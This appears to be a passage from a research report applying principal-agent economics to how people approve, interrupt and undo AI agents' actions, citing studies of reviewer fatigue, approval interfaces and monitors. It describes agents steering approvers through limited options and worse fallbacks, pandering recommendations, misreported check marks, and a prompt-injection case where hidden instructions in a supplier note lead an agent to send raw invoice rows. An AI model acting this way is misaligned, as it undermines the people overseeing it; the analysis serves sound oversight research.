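People clearly adjust their reviewing to the effort and risk involved, but the rewards researchers have tried restored only part of the missing scrutiny. Inattention, misplaced trust, or rewards too small to justify the effort could explain the rest of the shortfall. Anthropic found that testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but this doesn't show which explanation is right. The testers may have grown tired or habituated, and each harmless prompt also gave them some reason to trust the agent more.

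An experimenter could separate these possibilities by changing one thing partway through a session. Suppose the approver learns that an unfamiliar agent has taken over, but the prompts look the same. She should start reading again if she had stopped because she trusted the first agent, since its record is little evidence about the new one, but she should keep clicking if she was approving out of habit. Now suppose the agent stays the same but its prompts get a new layout. An approver who was clicking out of habit should notice more, while one who had decided that review wasn't worth her time has no new reason to resume it. If neither change gets her reading again but a break does, she was probably tired.

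The experimenter could also print the possible loss on each prompt and vary it from $20 to $20,000. An approver who weighs the effort of reviewing against the possible loss should catch more errors as the amount rises. If she still misses $20,000 errors that she finds easily when given the same request on its own, low stakes can't be why she misses them.

The answer matters because the two problems need different remedies. An approver who finds that review isn't worth the time needs quicker checks or more at stake. Telling her to be careful asks her to put in more effort than the review is worth to her. An approver whose attention fails is already trying, so a penalty for mistakes may add little, but shorter sessions or more varied prompts could help. Removing harmless requests should help both approvers, because it saves time and makes harmful requests a larger share of the rest.

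## How the proposer steers an attentive approver

Suppose the workshop owner reads everything. When the agent asks to pay $3,800 for invoice 2207, she already knows that six of the forty boards haven't arrived, and she has confirmed that the new account number is genuine. The money is due tomorrow, and she can press Allow or Refuse. She thinks there is a one in three chance that the missing boards, worth $570, will never come, so allowing the payment costs her $190 on average. Refusing means paying late, which she expects to cost $250 in fees and lost goodwill, so she presses Allow. Paying $3,230 for the boards that arrived would probably have avoided both costs, but she had no button for that.

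The approver chose correctly between the two buttons, and reading for longer wouldn't have changed her answer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate gains real authority because the principal knows too little, whereas here the agent gains it by deciding which options the approver is given.

### What refusing costs

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this kind of power in local votes on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget. If voters reject it, spending is set at an amount fixed by law, such as zero or last year's budget. The official knows what the voters want and tries to spend as much as possible, perhaps because they sincerely believe in the service. The voters know exactly what they are voting on, so the result doesn't depend on carelessness or deception.

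The same reasoning applies to one approver. Suppose the owner asks an agent to arrange a month of online advertising, and the agent's developer also sells the advertising. She would ideally spend $400, and she dislikes spending too much as strongly as spending too little by the same amount. The developer wants her to spend $1,000. If refusing leaves her with no advertising, she ends up $400 from her ideal, so she will approve any amount up to $800. An agent that serves the developer therefore proposes $800, and she approves twice what she wanted to spend, though she is hardly better off than with no advertising.

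Now suppose that last month's campaign, which cost 3, continues if she refuses. Refusal then leaves her only 1 unit from her ideal, so she will approve nothing above 5. If v is her ideal and s is what refusal leaves, the most she will approve is

v + (v − s) = 2v − s

as long as s is below v. The developer's own wish for 10 doesn't appear in the formula. It matters only if the developer wants less than the limit.

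Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will agree to spend on the new one. But under a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best new bridge would be the same whatever the condition of the old one, as long as replacing it was worthwhile.

Stricter control can therefore backfire. In the 1970s, Congress was considering zero-base budgeting, which would make federal agencies justify their whole budgets from scratch every few years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen agencies whose work nobody wanted to end, because refusing their budgets could leave no service at all. Similarly, an owner who demands approval for every dollar of advertising can be led to approve 8, whereas if she lets the agent spend 3 without asking, it can win approval for at most 5.

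The model leaves out an obvious defense, which is to make a counterproposal. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledges that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process." Its voters face one proposal and can't offer another, but the owner can type "spend $400." If typing that is as much trouble to her as being 1 unit from her ideal, she will refuse anything above 5, even when a plain refusal would leave her with nothing. An agent that revises its proposals quickly and easily has much less of this power than a school superintendent.

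But she has to know what to ask for. She knows her advertising budget, whereas someone who has never heard of paying part of an invoice may not think of it. An accurate description of the full payment won't suggest it either. Some users do notice that they need another choice. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), four of the twelve participants wanted to suggest an alternative when an agent stopped for approval, rather than only accept or reject its proposal.

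### What an interested adviser reveals

In the advertising example, the owner could judge each proposal for herself. More often, an owner depends on the agent to tell her how good a proposal is, so the agent can also steer her through what it says.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes an adviser who knows the truth, wants something slightly different from what the listener wants, and can lie without penalty. Suppose the best advertising budget for the owner is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, and only the agent knows it. The agent's developer always does best if the owner spends 1 more than that. If the owner believed exact figures, the agent would add 1 to each, and she would learn to subtract it, so no exact figure can be credible.

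A vaguer message can be credible. In the most informative arrangement, the agent says only whether the best budget is below or above 3, and the owner spends the midpoint of the reported range, either 1.5 or 6.5. When the best budget is exactly 3, the developer would like 4, which is equally far from both amounts. On either side of 3, the true message gets the developer closer to what it wants, so the agent has no reason to lie. If the developer wanted only 0.1 more than the owner, the agent could credibly distinguish seven ranges. If it wanted 2.5 more, the agent could tell her nothing useful. Reading the message more carefully doesn't help her, because it doesn't contain the detail she needs.

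An agent can mislead a principal even when they agree about almost everything. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), the agent ranks the proposals exactly as the principal does, and their only conflict is that the agent gets nothing if she rejects them all.

Suppose the owner is considering changing timber suppliers, and her present one is worth 5.2 to her. Yard A is worth either 1 or 7, and yard B either 4 or 6, with equal chances. Only the agent can find out which. Its developer earns a commission that rises with the chosen yard's value to her, but earns nothing if she keeps her present supplier. If the agent always named the better yard, its recommendations would be as follows.

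| Value of yard A | Value of yard B | Honest recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | A |
| 7 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 6 | B |
| 1 | 4 | B |

If the agent were honest, then whenever it recommended A, that yard would be worth 7. Whenever it recommended B, that yard would be worth 5 on average, less than her present supplier, so she would refuse it. The agent would then do better to recommend A even when A is worth 1 and B is worth 4.

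She knows this, and they settle on a compromise. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, the agent recommends A a third of the time. This raises the average value of a recommended B to 5.2, which makes her indifferent between accepting and rejecting it, and she accepts it one time in four. She always accepts A. Although she allows correctly for the agent's slant, she sometimes gets the yard worth 1 when both she and the developer would have preferred the one worth 4. Her average payoff is 5.75, compared with 6 if the agent always named the better yard and she always agreed.

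Che and colleagues say that a principal rubber-stamps a project if she is certain to accept it when the agent recommends it. In their model, an agent whose advice has any influence is honest only if the principal would rubber-stamp every project, and a principal who is harder to persuade gets worse advice.

A better fallback can therefore hurt the owner. As the value of her present supplier rises from 5 to 5.5, the agent slants its advice more and her payoff falls from 6 to 5.5. Romer and Rosenthal found instead that a good fallback protects the approver, because their voters can see how good a proposal is and reject more proposals when the fallback improves. The owner can't see how good a yard is, so raising her standard gives the agent more reason to recommend whatever will pass.

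Che and colleagues also show that whenever advice involves this kind of pandering, the principal would do better to hand over the decision entirely. In the example she would earn 6. Handing over the decision makes sense when the choice is between two yards that are both worth something to her, but not when a payment may go to a fraudster.

### When the agent isn't trying to steer

Some of these results depend on a proposer that pursues an aim, and an AI agent may not have one. But the range of proposals the owner will approve depends only on her own preferences and on what happens if she refuses. Suppose the agent's advertising proposals are spread randomly and evenly between 0 and 10. If refusal leaves advertising at 0, she approves 80% of them and ends up 2.4 units from her ideal on average. If refusal leaves it at 3, she approves 20% and ends up 0.9 units away on average. So a worse outcome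 from refusal hurts her even when the agent is merely bad at the job. But an agent working for the developer would have put her 4 units away in the first case, because it would always propose the most she would accept.

Crawford and Sobel's result also requires the adviser to choose its words according to how the listener will respond, and the listener to know which way the adviser is biased. An agent that misreads a price list gives the approver an exact but wrong figure, and she can't correct it by assuming that all the agent's figures are too high.

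An agent could pander without planning to if its training rewarded proposals that users approve. It might learn, for example, to propose paying invoices in full because partial payments prompt questions. Unlike the principal in Che and colleagues' model, the agent's owner probably wouldn't know which proposals training had favored, so she couldn't allow for the slant.

An agent can also leave out an option, or present it badly, without any strategic reason. Park applies Aghion and Tirole's argument to this case: a system that "proposes the menu of options and the framing of trade-offs" can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off. This requires no strategy because the vendor's training has already limited what the system is likely to recommend.

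Park calls the range of recommendations that a model can actually give its behavioural feasible set. To estimate how hard a recommendation is to reverse, Park starts with p, the share of the time that the model recommends its usual option when nobody is pressing it either way. To make it favor the other option, its behavior must move by at least

½ × ln(1/(4p(1 − p)))

This distance, a standard measure from information theory, is 0.51 when p is 90%, 1.61 when p is 99% and 2.76 when p is 99.9%. In the business dilemmas described earlier, pressure reversed the trained Llama model's answer in two of the four scenarios with the shortest distances and in none of the nine with the longest.

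Whether a model reversed its answer depended on both the subject and the vendor. Neither commercial model reversed its answer in scenarios about physical safety or honesty. In scenarios about harm to third parties, OpenAI's model reversed in 78% of cases and Anthropic's in 11%. Two managers who described the same dilemma and the same pressures to their systems could get opposite recommendations because their companies had bought from different vendors.

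Training also changed whose interests the model put first. Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight business decisions, such as how to cut costs. The raw model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. For the trained model, the figures were 28% and 42%. The trained model's priorities were still almost as far from equal weighting as the raw model's. A manager could read either ranking carefully and find nothing odd about it.

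Still, Park supplied both options in every dilemma, and no manager had to approve anything. The experiments don't show that models leave options out, but they support the claim that training limits what a model recommends. Whether this gives the model real authority depends on what the manager sees. A manager who sees both options can pick the one the model didn't recommend, but one who sees only the recommendation and two buttons is in the same position as the workshop owner with invoice 2207.

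### Approving one step at a time

When a group approves by vote, dividing a task into small requests can reduce its control, even though the group gets more chances to stop. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a chair who makes a series of proposals and adapts each one to the result of the last vote. In the paper's example, three voters start with a policy that they all prefer to the chair's favorite. After three majority votes, they adopt the chair's favorite, even though every voter foresees where the votes will lead. At each vote, a majority prefers the outcome that approving would lead to over the one that rejecting would lead to.

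That trick relies on majorities whose preferences form a cycle. Each comparison can have a different pair of voters in the majority, so the group can prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. One person with consistent preferences has no such cycle. If she prefers each step to the last, she also prefers the final outcome to where she started. Ali and colleagues extend their result to other voting rules when the chair can add payments to a proposal, but only to rules that give no voter a veto. A single approver has a veto, so the extension doesn't apply to her. The owner is therefore safe from this form of manipulation if she understands each step and where it leads.

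She loses that safety when an earlier step changes what she is left with if she later refuses. Suppose the agent first asks to cancel last month's advertising to make room for a new campaign. She agrees because she expects the new one to cost about 4. Before she agreed, refusing would have left her with 3, and the agent could get at most 5. Now refusing leaves her with nothing, and the agent can get 8. If she had seen both requests together, she would have kept the old campaign. Romer and Rosenthal's official could not change the fallback because the law set it, but an agent that acts between requests often can. The agent may do this unintentionally, since many jobs require removing the old arrangement before setting up the new one.

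Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. The agent follows hidden instructions in one supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, the agent may send files, and the filename looks normal. The request is wrong because of how the agent built the file several steps earlier.

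The researchers tested whether a better display would help people catch such requests. In the experiment, 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, twelve each. Half the requests broke a restriction that the user had set. Some violations were visible in the request itself, while others showed up only in combination with earlier steps. Each participant used one of four interfaces:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
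- a detailed prompt that added the exact file, recipient and other settings
- a log that also showed the user's original restriction and every earlier step in order of time
- a ledger with the same facts as the log, rearranged to show what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps

For report.csv, the ledger showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It included the user's restriction word for word, but the participant had to decide whether the action broke it.

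Unsafe approvals fell from 55.0% with the conventional prompt to 24.2% with the ledger. Participants also refused more harmless requests, so the fairest single score is the detection rate minus the false refusal rate, which would be about zero for someone who refused everything or refused at random.

| Interface | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference in points | Median time per decision |
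|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 | 16 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 | 23 seconds |
| Log in order of time | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 | 39 seconds |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log scored 18.3 points higher than the conventional prompt, and rearranging the same facts into the ledger added 6.7. The ledger's advantage over the log could be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the ledger cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, as participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display.

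These results suggest that reading can partly protect an approver. People who saw the history caught many violations that others missed, but somebody had to collect that history and put it on the screen. Participants with the conventional prompt couldn't tell what report.csv contained, however long they studied the prompt.

The benefit would be smaller in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests and ten are harmful. At the rates in the experiment, a user with the conventional prompt would approve five or six of the ten and wrongly refuse about 830 harmless requests. With the ledger, she would approve two or three and wrongly refuse about 1,415. Real users would probably refuse far fewer harmless requests than participants who had learned to expect a harmful request half the time, but they might also catch fewer harmful ones.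 Reading the ledger took 17 seconds longer per request, or $0.28 at $60 an hour. Even without counting the extra wrong refusals, the ledger would be worth using only if a harmful action cost more than about $900 on average.

The participants also had the advantage of a ledger containing only true statements. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software that produces those statements caught 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for the other six.

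### Clearer displays and false confidence

A display that helps people check an agent's work can also make them think they have checked it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies using a web-browsing agent, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The participants mostly judged finished answers rather than requests to act, but like approvers, they had to reconstruct what the agent had done.

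In the opening study, people gave the agent tasks and watched it work in Magentic-UI, an interface that lists each step with explanations and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two people noticed. The agent made these choices on the user's behalf and carried on, and neither looked like an error in the list of steps.

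The researchers then tried three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. These figures are only suggestive because the tasks differed between designs. Participants' explanations are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. They had trusted steps that the agent carried out badly because the plan looked sensible.

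For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with links to the agent's steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the original. Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the two extra correct judgments came from no longer rejecting correct answers.

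Confidence rose most among people who accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The study had so few participants that all of these estimates are rough, and it may have missed a real effect of the new display on accuracy. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

The new display may have raised confidence because it put a green check mark beside each requirement the agent reported meeting. The researchers added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so participants saw a check mark even when that account was wrong. The ledger in the 80-person experiment was designed to avoid this problem by relying on a separate record of what the agent did. Its designers haven't yet tested whether people would notice if the ledger were wrong, and they call that a necessary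 next study. The agent wrote the note telling the workshop owner that invoice 2207 matches the order, and no separate record supports it.

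## What control remains outside the approval prompt

Suppose the workshop owner approves every payment without reading the request, or has changed a setting so that the agent no longer asks. She can still refuse a payment if something alarms her, stop the agent halfway through a run, try to get money back, or cancel her subscription. None of these requires her to read every request, but each works only in some circumstances.

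### A veto that she never uses

An owner keeps the right to refuse even if she goes months without using it. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argued that authority below the top of a firm is only lent. On that view, an owner who switches off her approval prompts has lent the agent a right that she can reclaim with a click. Unlike an employer, she doesn't have to worry that reclaiming it will look like breaking a promise.

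The right to decide may not be worth keeping. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares a principal who consults a better-informed subordinate before deciding with one who delegates the decision. Delegating is better unless the conflict of interest is large compared with the principal's uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

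The advertising example shows how a veto can hurt. As before, only the agent knows the best budget, which could be anything from $0 to $1,000, and its developer wants to spend $100 more than that. If the user lets the agent choose, she always overspends by $100. Suppose instead that she can veto the agent's request, in which case last month's $300 campaign continues. One stable pattern of requests and answers follows.

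| Best budget | What she ends up spending | Her average error |
|---|---|---|
| Below $200 | $100 more than the best budget | $100 |
| $200 to $400 | $300 | $50 |
| $400 to $600 | $700 | $200 |
| Above $600 | $100 more than the best budget | $100 |

The veto helps her in the second row, where staying at $300 is better for her than accepting what the developer wants, but it hurts her more in the third. When the best budget is $450, the developer would like $550, but she can't trust a request for $550, because the agent would also make it when the best budget was $390, and then she would rather stay at $300. The agent therefore has to ask for $700, which the developer prefers to $300 only if the best budget is at least $400. The best budget is then $500 on average, as far from $300 as from $700, so she accepts. Over all four rows her average error is $110, compared with $100 if she had let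 the agent choose.

*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) restates Dessein's condition for this kind of example. Letting the agent choose is better than keeping the veto if the developer's bias is at most a third of the gap between the fallback and the largest possible budget. Here that limit is $233. If the owner would still spend $800 after refusing, the limit would be $67, and with a bias of $100 she would do better to keep the veto, unless she was very averse to risk.

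Mylovanov's own result is more favorable to vetoes because in it the principal chooses what happens when she refuses. Suppose a refusal meant spending $900. The agent would ask for $100 more than the best budget, up to a total of $900. She would approve every request, and her average error would fall to $90. The unused veto would still limit spending to $900, but a simple $900 spending cap would have the same effect in this example.

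A veto also does better than delegation in other models. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto beats delegation at any feasible difference of interests if it deters the subordinate from making poor proposals. According to *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), a veto is the best arrangement without payments between the two sides when the proposer wants the same thing whatever the facts are. A developer that earned the same fee for every sale would be such a proposer.

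In these models, both the harm and the benefit arise because the proposer adjusts its requests to the chance of refusal. An agent that has misread an email doesn't make that adjustment, so the owner's veto helps only if she happens to know something that reveals the mistake, such as a phone call from Harlow Timber warning customers about fake emails. But if training has taught the agent to seek approval, a veto that she never uses may keep some bad requests from reaching her.

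### Why people hold on to the right

People also hold on to the right to decide against their material interest. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) had subjects play a game in which the player with authority could delegate it, and many kept it even when delegating would have left them materially better off. In a lecture on an earlier version of the paper, Fehr (2010) reported that loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, predicted who would keep authority. Dessein and Holden cite Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) as evidence that many people value a right to decide for its own sake.

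This could explain why somebody would keep prompts that catch almost nothing, but not why they don't read them. In the 2013 experiment, the players in control put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many of their subordinates put in too little. Fehr's lecture describes a substantial minority of subordinates who made no effort at all, although they would have earned money by trying. People who approve an agent's actions often keep the right to decide, like the players in control, but make little effort, like the subordinates.

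If loss aversion matters here too, people who start with prompts should be more likely to keep them, because switching them off means giving something up. Anthropic has since changed the starting point. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans began with the automated reviewer in charge, unless the user had already chosen another default. Comparing people who joined just before that date with people who joined just after it would show how many choose prompts when they have to request them.

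### Stopping the agent partway

Some rules made by British ministers become law only if Parliament approves them, while others become law unless Parliament objects within 40 days. Mylovanov cites both procedures as examples of a veto. An approval prompt works like the first procedure, and interrupting the agent works like the second, except that the user may have only seconds to object.

In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how often Claude Code's users approve actions beforehand and how often they interrupt the agent while it works. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent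 starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it.) Anthropic explains that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That may well be right, but other explanations also fit the figures. Everyone in the comparison had signed up within the previous few months, so a user with 750 sessions was unusually heavy and may have been bolder from the start. Anthropic notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers toward manual approval. Both trends are averages over all users, so they don't show that the people who switched off prompts are the ones who interrupt. Experienced users also interrupt less often per action than beginners if their turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions.

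Users seem to interrupt agents mostly to get the job done rather than to prevent damage. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical information or corrected something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed what they wanted (5%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic didn't count those separately.

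Users may also not have time to interrupt. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A longer turn leaves more time to step in, but fewer people will watch all of it. The workshop owner can't react before a single payment goes through. But if she noticed something wrong with the first of twenty payments, she could still stop the other nineteen.

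Sometimes the agent stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, which lets the user decide how to proceed instead of only allowing or refusing an action. However, the agent chooses when to ask and which options to offer, and it may not stop if it doesn't notice that it has misunderstood something.

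Programming is also easy to supervise this way, as Anthropic acknowledges, because users can run the code and see whether it works. The owner can't test a payment like that. To check it, she would have to open the same files she would have needed to approve it properly.

### Undoing the action afterwards

Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision later at a cost. Suppose the human buyer signs with a timber yard, and the owner then learns that another yard would have been better. Canceling the contract would cost her $1,000. She leaves it alone if switching is worth $400 to her, but cancels if switching is worth $3,000, which leaves her $2,000 better off.

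The principal has more control than if she had given up the right altogether, but less than if she had required prior approval, because she puts up with every mistake that does less harm than reversing it would. Aghion and Tirole's examples include a president whom the legislature can remove by impeachment, and managers who can lose control of a company in a takeover. Both procedures are too burdensome to use over small disagreements.

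Waiving prior approval of an AI agent's actions mainly saves the owner time, while a human subordinate given the same freedom also shows more initiative. If an hour of the owner's time is worth $60, she should spend it on the phone if that would recover the $570 for the missing boards, but not to recover a $20 overpayment. If a fraudster has already emptied the account that received the $3,800, she may be unable to recover the money, however hard she tries.

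She also has to find out about the mistake soon, because a supplier will readily correct last week's invoice but may dispute one from last year. Even if the reversal succeeds, she has still spent the hour on the phone.

### How much harm still gets through

A hypothetical example shows how these powers combine. Suppose an agent attempts 100 equally harmful actions. The user catches 13.6% of them at the approval prompt, the rate among Anthropic's paid testers, which leaves 86.4. The user then interrupts 20% of those, leaving 69.1, and later undoes half of the rest, leaving 34.6. The interruption and reversal rates are made up. In this example, about 35% of the harm remains, or 69% if the actions can't be undone.

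| What the user does | Harm that stands if half can be undone | Harm that stands if none can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Answers prompts and watches | 35% | 69% |
| Watches, with prompts off | 40% | 80% |
| Answers prompts but doesn't watch | 43% | 86% |
| Neither | 50% | 100% |

With these numbers, switching off the prompts adds about five points of lasting harm when reversal works half the time, and about eleven when nothing can be undone. Poor prompts are therefore most worth keeping for irreversible actions. Those actions may also do more damage each time. If ten of the 100 were irreversible and each did ten times as much harm as the others, 53% of the total harm would remain even with all three protections.

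The 20% and the half must apply only to the mistakes that the earlier steps missed. A company that measured each protection separately and multiplied the results would probably be too optimistic, because every stage tends to catch the same obvious mistakes and miss the same subtle ones.

The example also helps assess whether users who switch off prompts have shifted their control to interruptions or given it up. To make up for the lost prompts, they would have to interrupt about 31% of harmful actions, up from 20%. In Anthropic's February study, the interruption rate nearly doubled with experience. If interruptions of harmful actions rose in proportion, they would more than make up for the lost prompts. But we can't tell whether they did, because most of the interruptions counted were about missing information or slow responses.

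Other figures suggest that people are giving up control. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules hardly limit the agent. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which it considers essentially equivalent. It doesn't specify whether those are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts.

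A user who writes a rule letting the agent run one project's tests makes the decision earlier, when they can think about it properly. But if the rule allows any Python program, the user has decided almost nothing in advance and must rely on watching the agent or undoing its mistakes. A programmer who skips prompts while watching the screen, with every file backed up, keeps much more control than one who skips them overnight on the only copy of the files. Anthropic counts both programmers the same way in its figures.

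Supervision also does not seem to increase with the difficulty of the work. Among actions taken through Anthropic's API, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Inside Anthropic, employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. That decline may be sensible, since a more reliable agent needs less correction. On the whole, the evidence supports Anthropic's view that some control has moved outside the approval prompt, at least among programmers, but it does not show that users have replaced all the oversight they switched off.

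### An operator who kept the release decision

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform operator who deliberately changed where she exercised control. She used AI agents to build a system for scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes, but she had no formal training in software and couldn't have checked the code line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

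She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's approach. The agent wrote the code, the project's tests ran, and a second agent that hadn't seen the first one's conversation reviewed the result. She then tried the new version on a private copy of the platform, and nothing reached the live system until she approved it. Agents never had access to live data, whatever she approved. They could propose lessons for later sessions, but she decided which ones to store.

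Her approval at release gave her real control over anything she could try herself. If a scheduling page didn't work properly, she could see it and refuse the change. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable, so she depended on reports from other software, and some of those were wrong. Several backup monitors confirmed only that a step had run, not that a working backup existed. One audit stopped running without sending anyone an error. Another report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate.

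In the worst incident, a monitor mistook a long-running job for a failure and disrupted the platform by repeatedly trying to repair the job automatically. The backup monitors are especially important to a user who relies on undoing actions, since she might discover the problem only when she needed the backup.

The operator had some defenses against this. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers, and she had each test checked by deliberately recreating the failure it was meant to catch. Ferris and Bonilla found that her checks covered 69 of 84 items from established security standards and health-privacy rules, but they caution that this doesn't show that the platform was secure. It is one case, the operator helped design the process she was describing, and the reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have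 shared its blind spots. The case does show that a person can keep real authority over some parts of a system while having only formal authority over others.

### Withdrawing permission and walking away

The owner's most drastic options are to revoke the agent's permissions or stop using it. Withdrawing access to the payment account is quick and doesn't require the owner to understand any particular invoice. It can't recover money already paid, but it limits later losses, so it is most useful against a mistake the agent keeps repeating.

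Users share this power with their company's administrator and the developer. An administrator can set Claude Code's default mode for everyone or turn off the automated reviewer, so employees choose their prompts only as far as the administrator allows. When the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code suspends any standing rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, and restores it when the user switches to another mode. This makes users safer, but the developer has still withdrawn a permission the user gave.

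The developer loses revenue when customers cancel their subscriptions, which gives it a reason to fix faults. The threat of cancellation works only if customers notice the faults and can manage without the product. The operator of the healthcare platform could not have built it alone, so she couldn't maintain it if she gave up her agents.

Leaving may also become harder over time. Ferris and Bonilla cite an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when people had to extend the program without the agent. The workshop owner can still match an invoice to a delivery note in five minutes. If she loses the habit, or dismisses the bookkeeper who had it, she will accept worse proposals before she cancels, much as Romer and Rosenthal's voters will pay more for a new bridge when the old one is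 falling down.

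## What the theory predicts for approval-based designs

The workshop owner's agent asks her about every file, email and payment because its developer set it up that way. It could instead ask only about payments, show her a plan, follow rules she has written, ask her bookkeeper as well, or send its requests to another AI system. The economic model makes a prediction about each design, and in every case real authority depends on what the person with the final say knows when she decides, how much effort it takes her to find out, and who settles the cases she never sees.

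### More prompts

Suppose a cautious developer makes the agent ask more often. The condition that Aghion and Tirole give for a principal with m subordinates also describes an approver with m requests of equal importance: (1 − αe)B = g′(mE). For the AI agent whose effort doesn't respond to review (α = 0.6, e = 5/6 and B = 1), it becomes

0.5 = 3mE

so mE is 1/6 however many requests there are. With one request, she has a one in six chance of learning enough to decide it herself. With ten, her chance is one in sixty for each. The nine extra prompts have added nothing to the number of decisions she really makes, and the agent has real authority over nearly all of them.

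The outlook is worse if answering prompts tires her. *Oversight Has a Capacity* treats attention as a limited supply that every prompt reduces. Its simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests she has answered reaches her capacity. After that, her chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, she catches every dangerous request if they are all among the first 25, but just under half if they are spread evenly over 125 requests.

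The paper pairs this reviewer with an AI guard that scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sends her the riskier ones. Because she tires, the guard does better by holding some actions back than by sending her everything, which would be safest if she never tired.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
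|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures depend on an assumed fatigue curve, as the author stresses, and nobody has fitted that curve to data from real people. The author also judged that 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where far fewer do, the safest share would probably be much lower. Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which supports the assumed decline. But they missed most of them even at the start, so it is too optimistic to assume that reviewers begin by catching everything.

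### Fewer prompts, chosen by someone

If prompts appear only for payments, deletions and outgoing messages, the owner knows before reading one that it may be worth her time, so the theory predicts that she will examine it more carefully. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend such a split. Agents would have standing permission for routine, easily reversed work, while high-stakes actions would need permission at the time, limited to the current task. The system would also require more of the approver as uncertainty rises, such as a justification for her answer.

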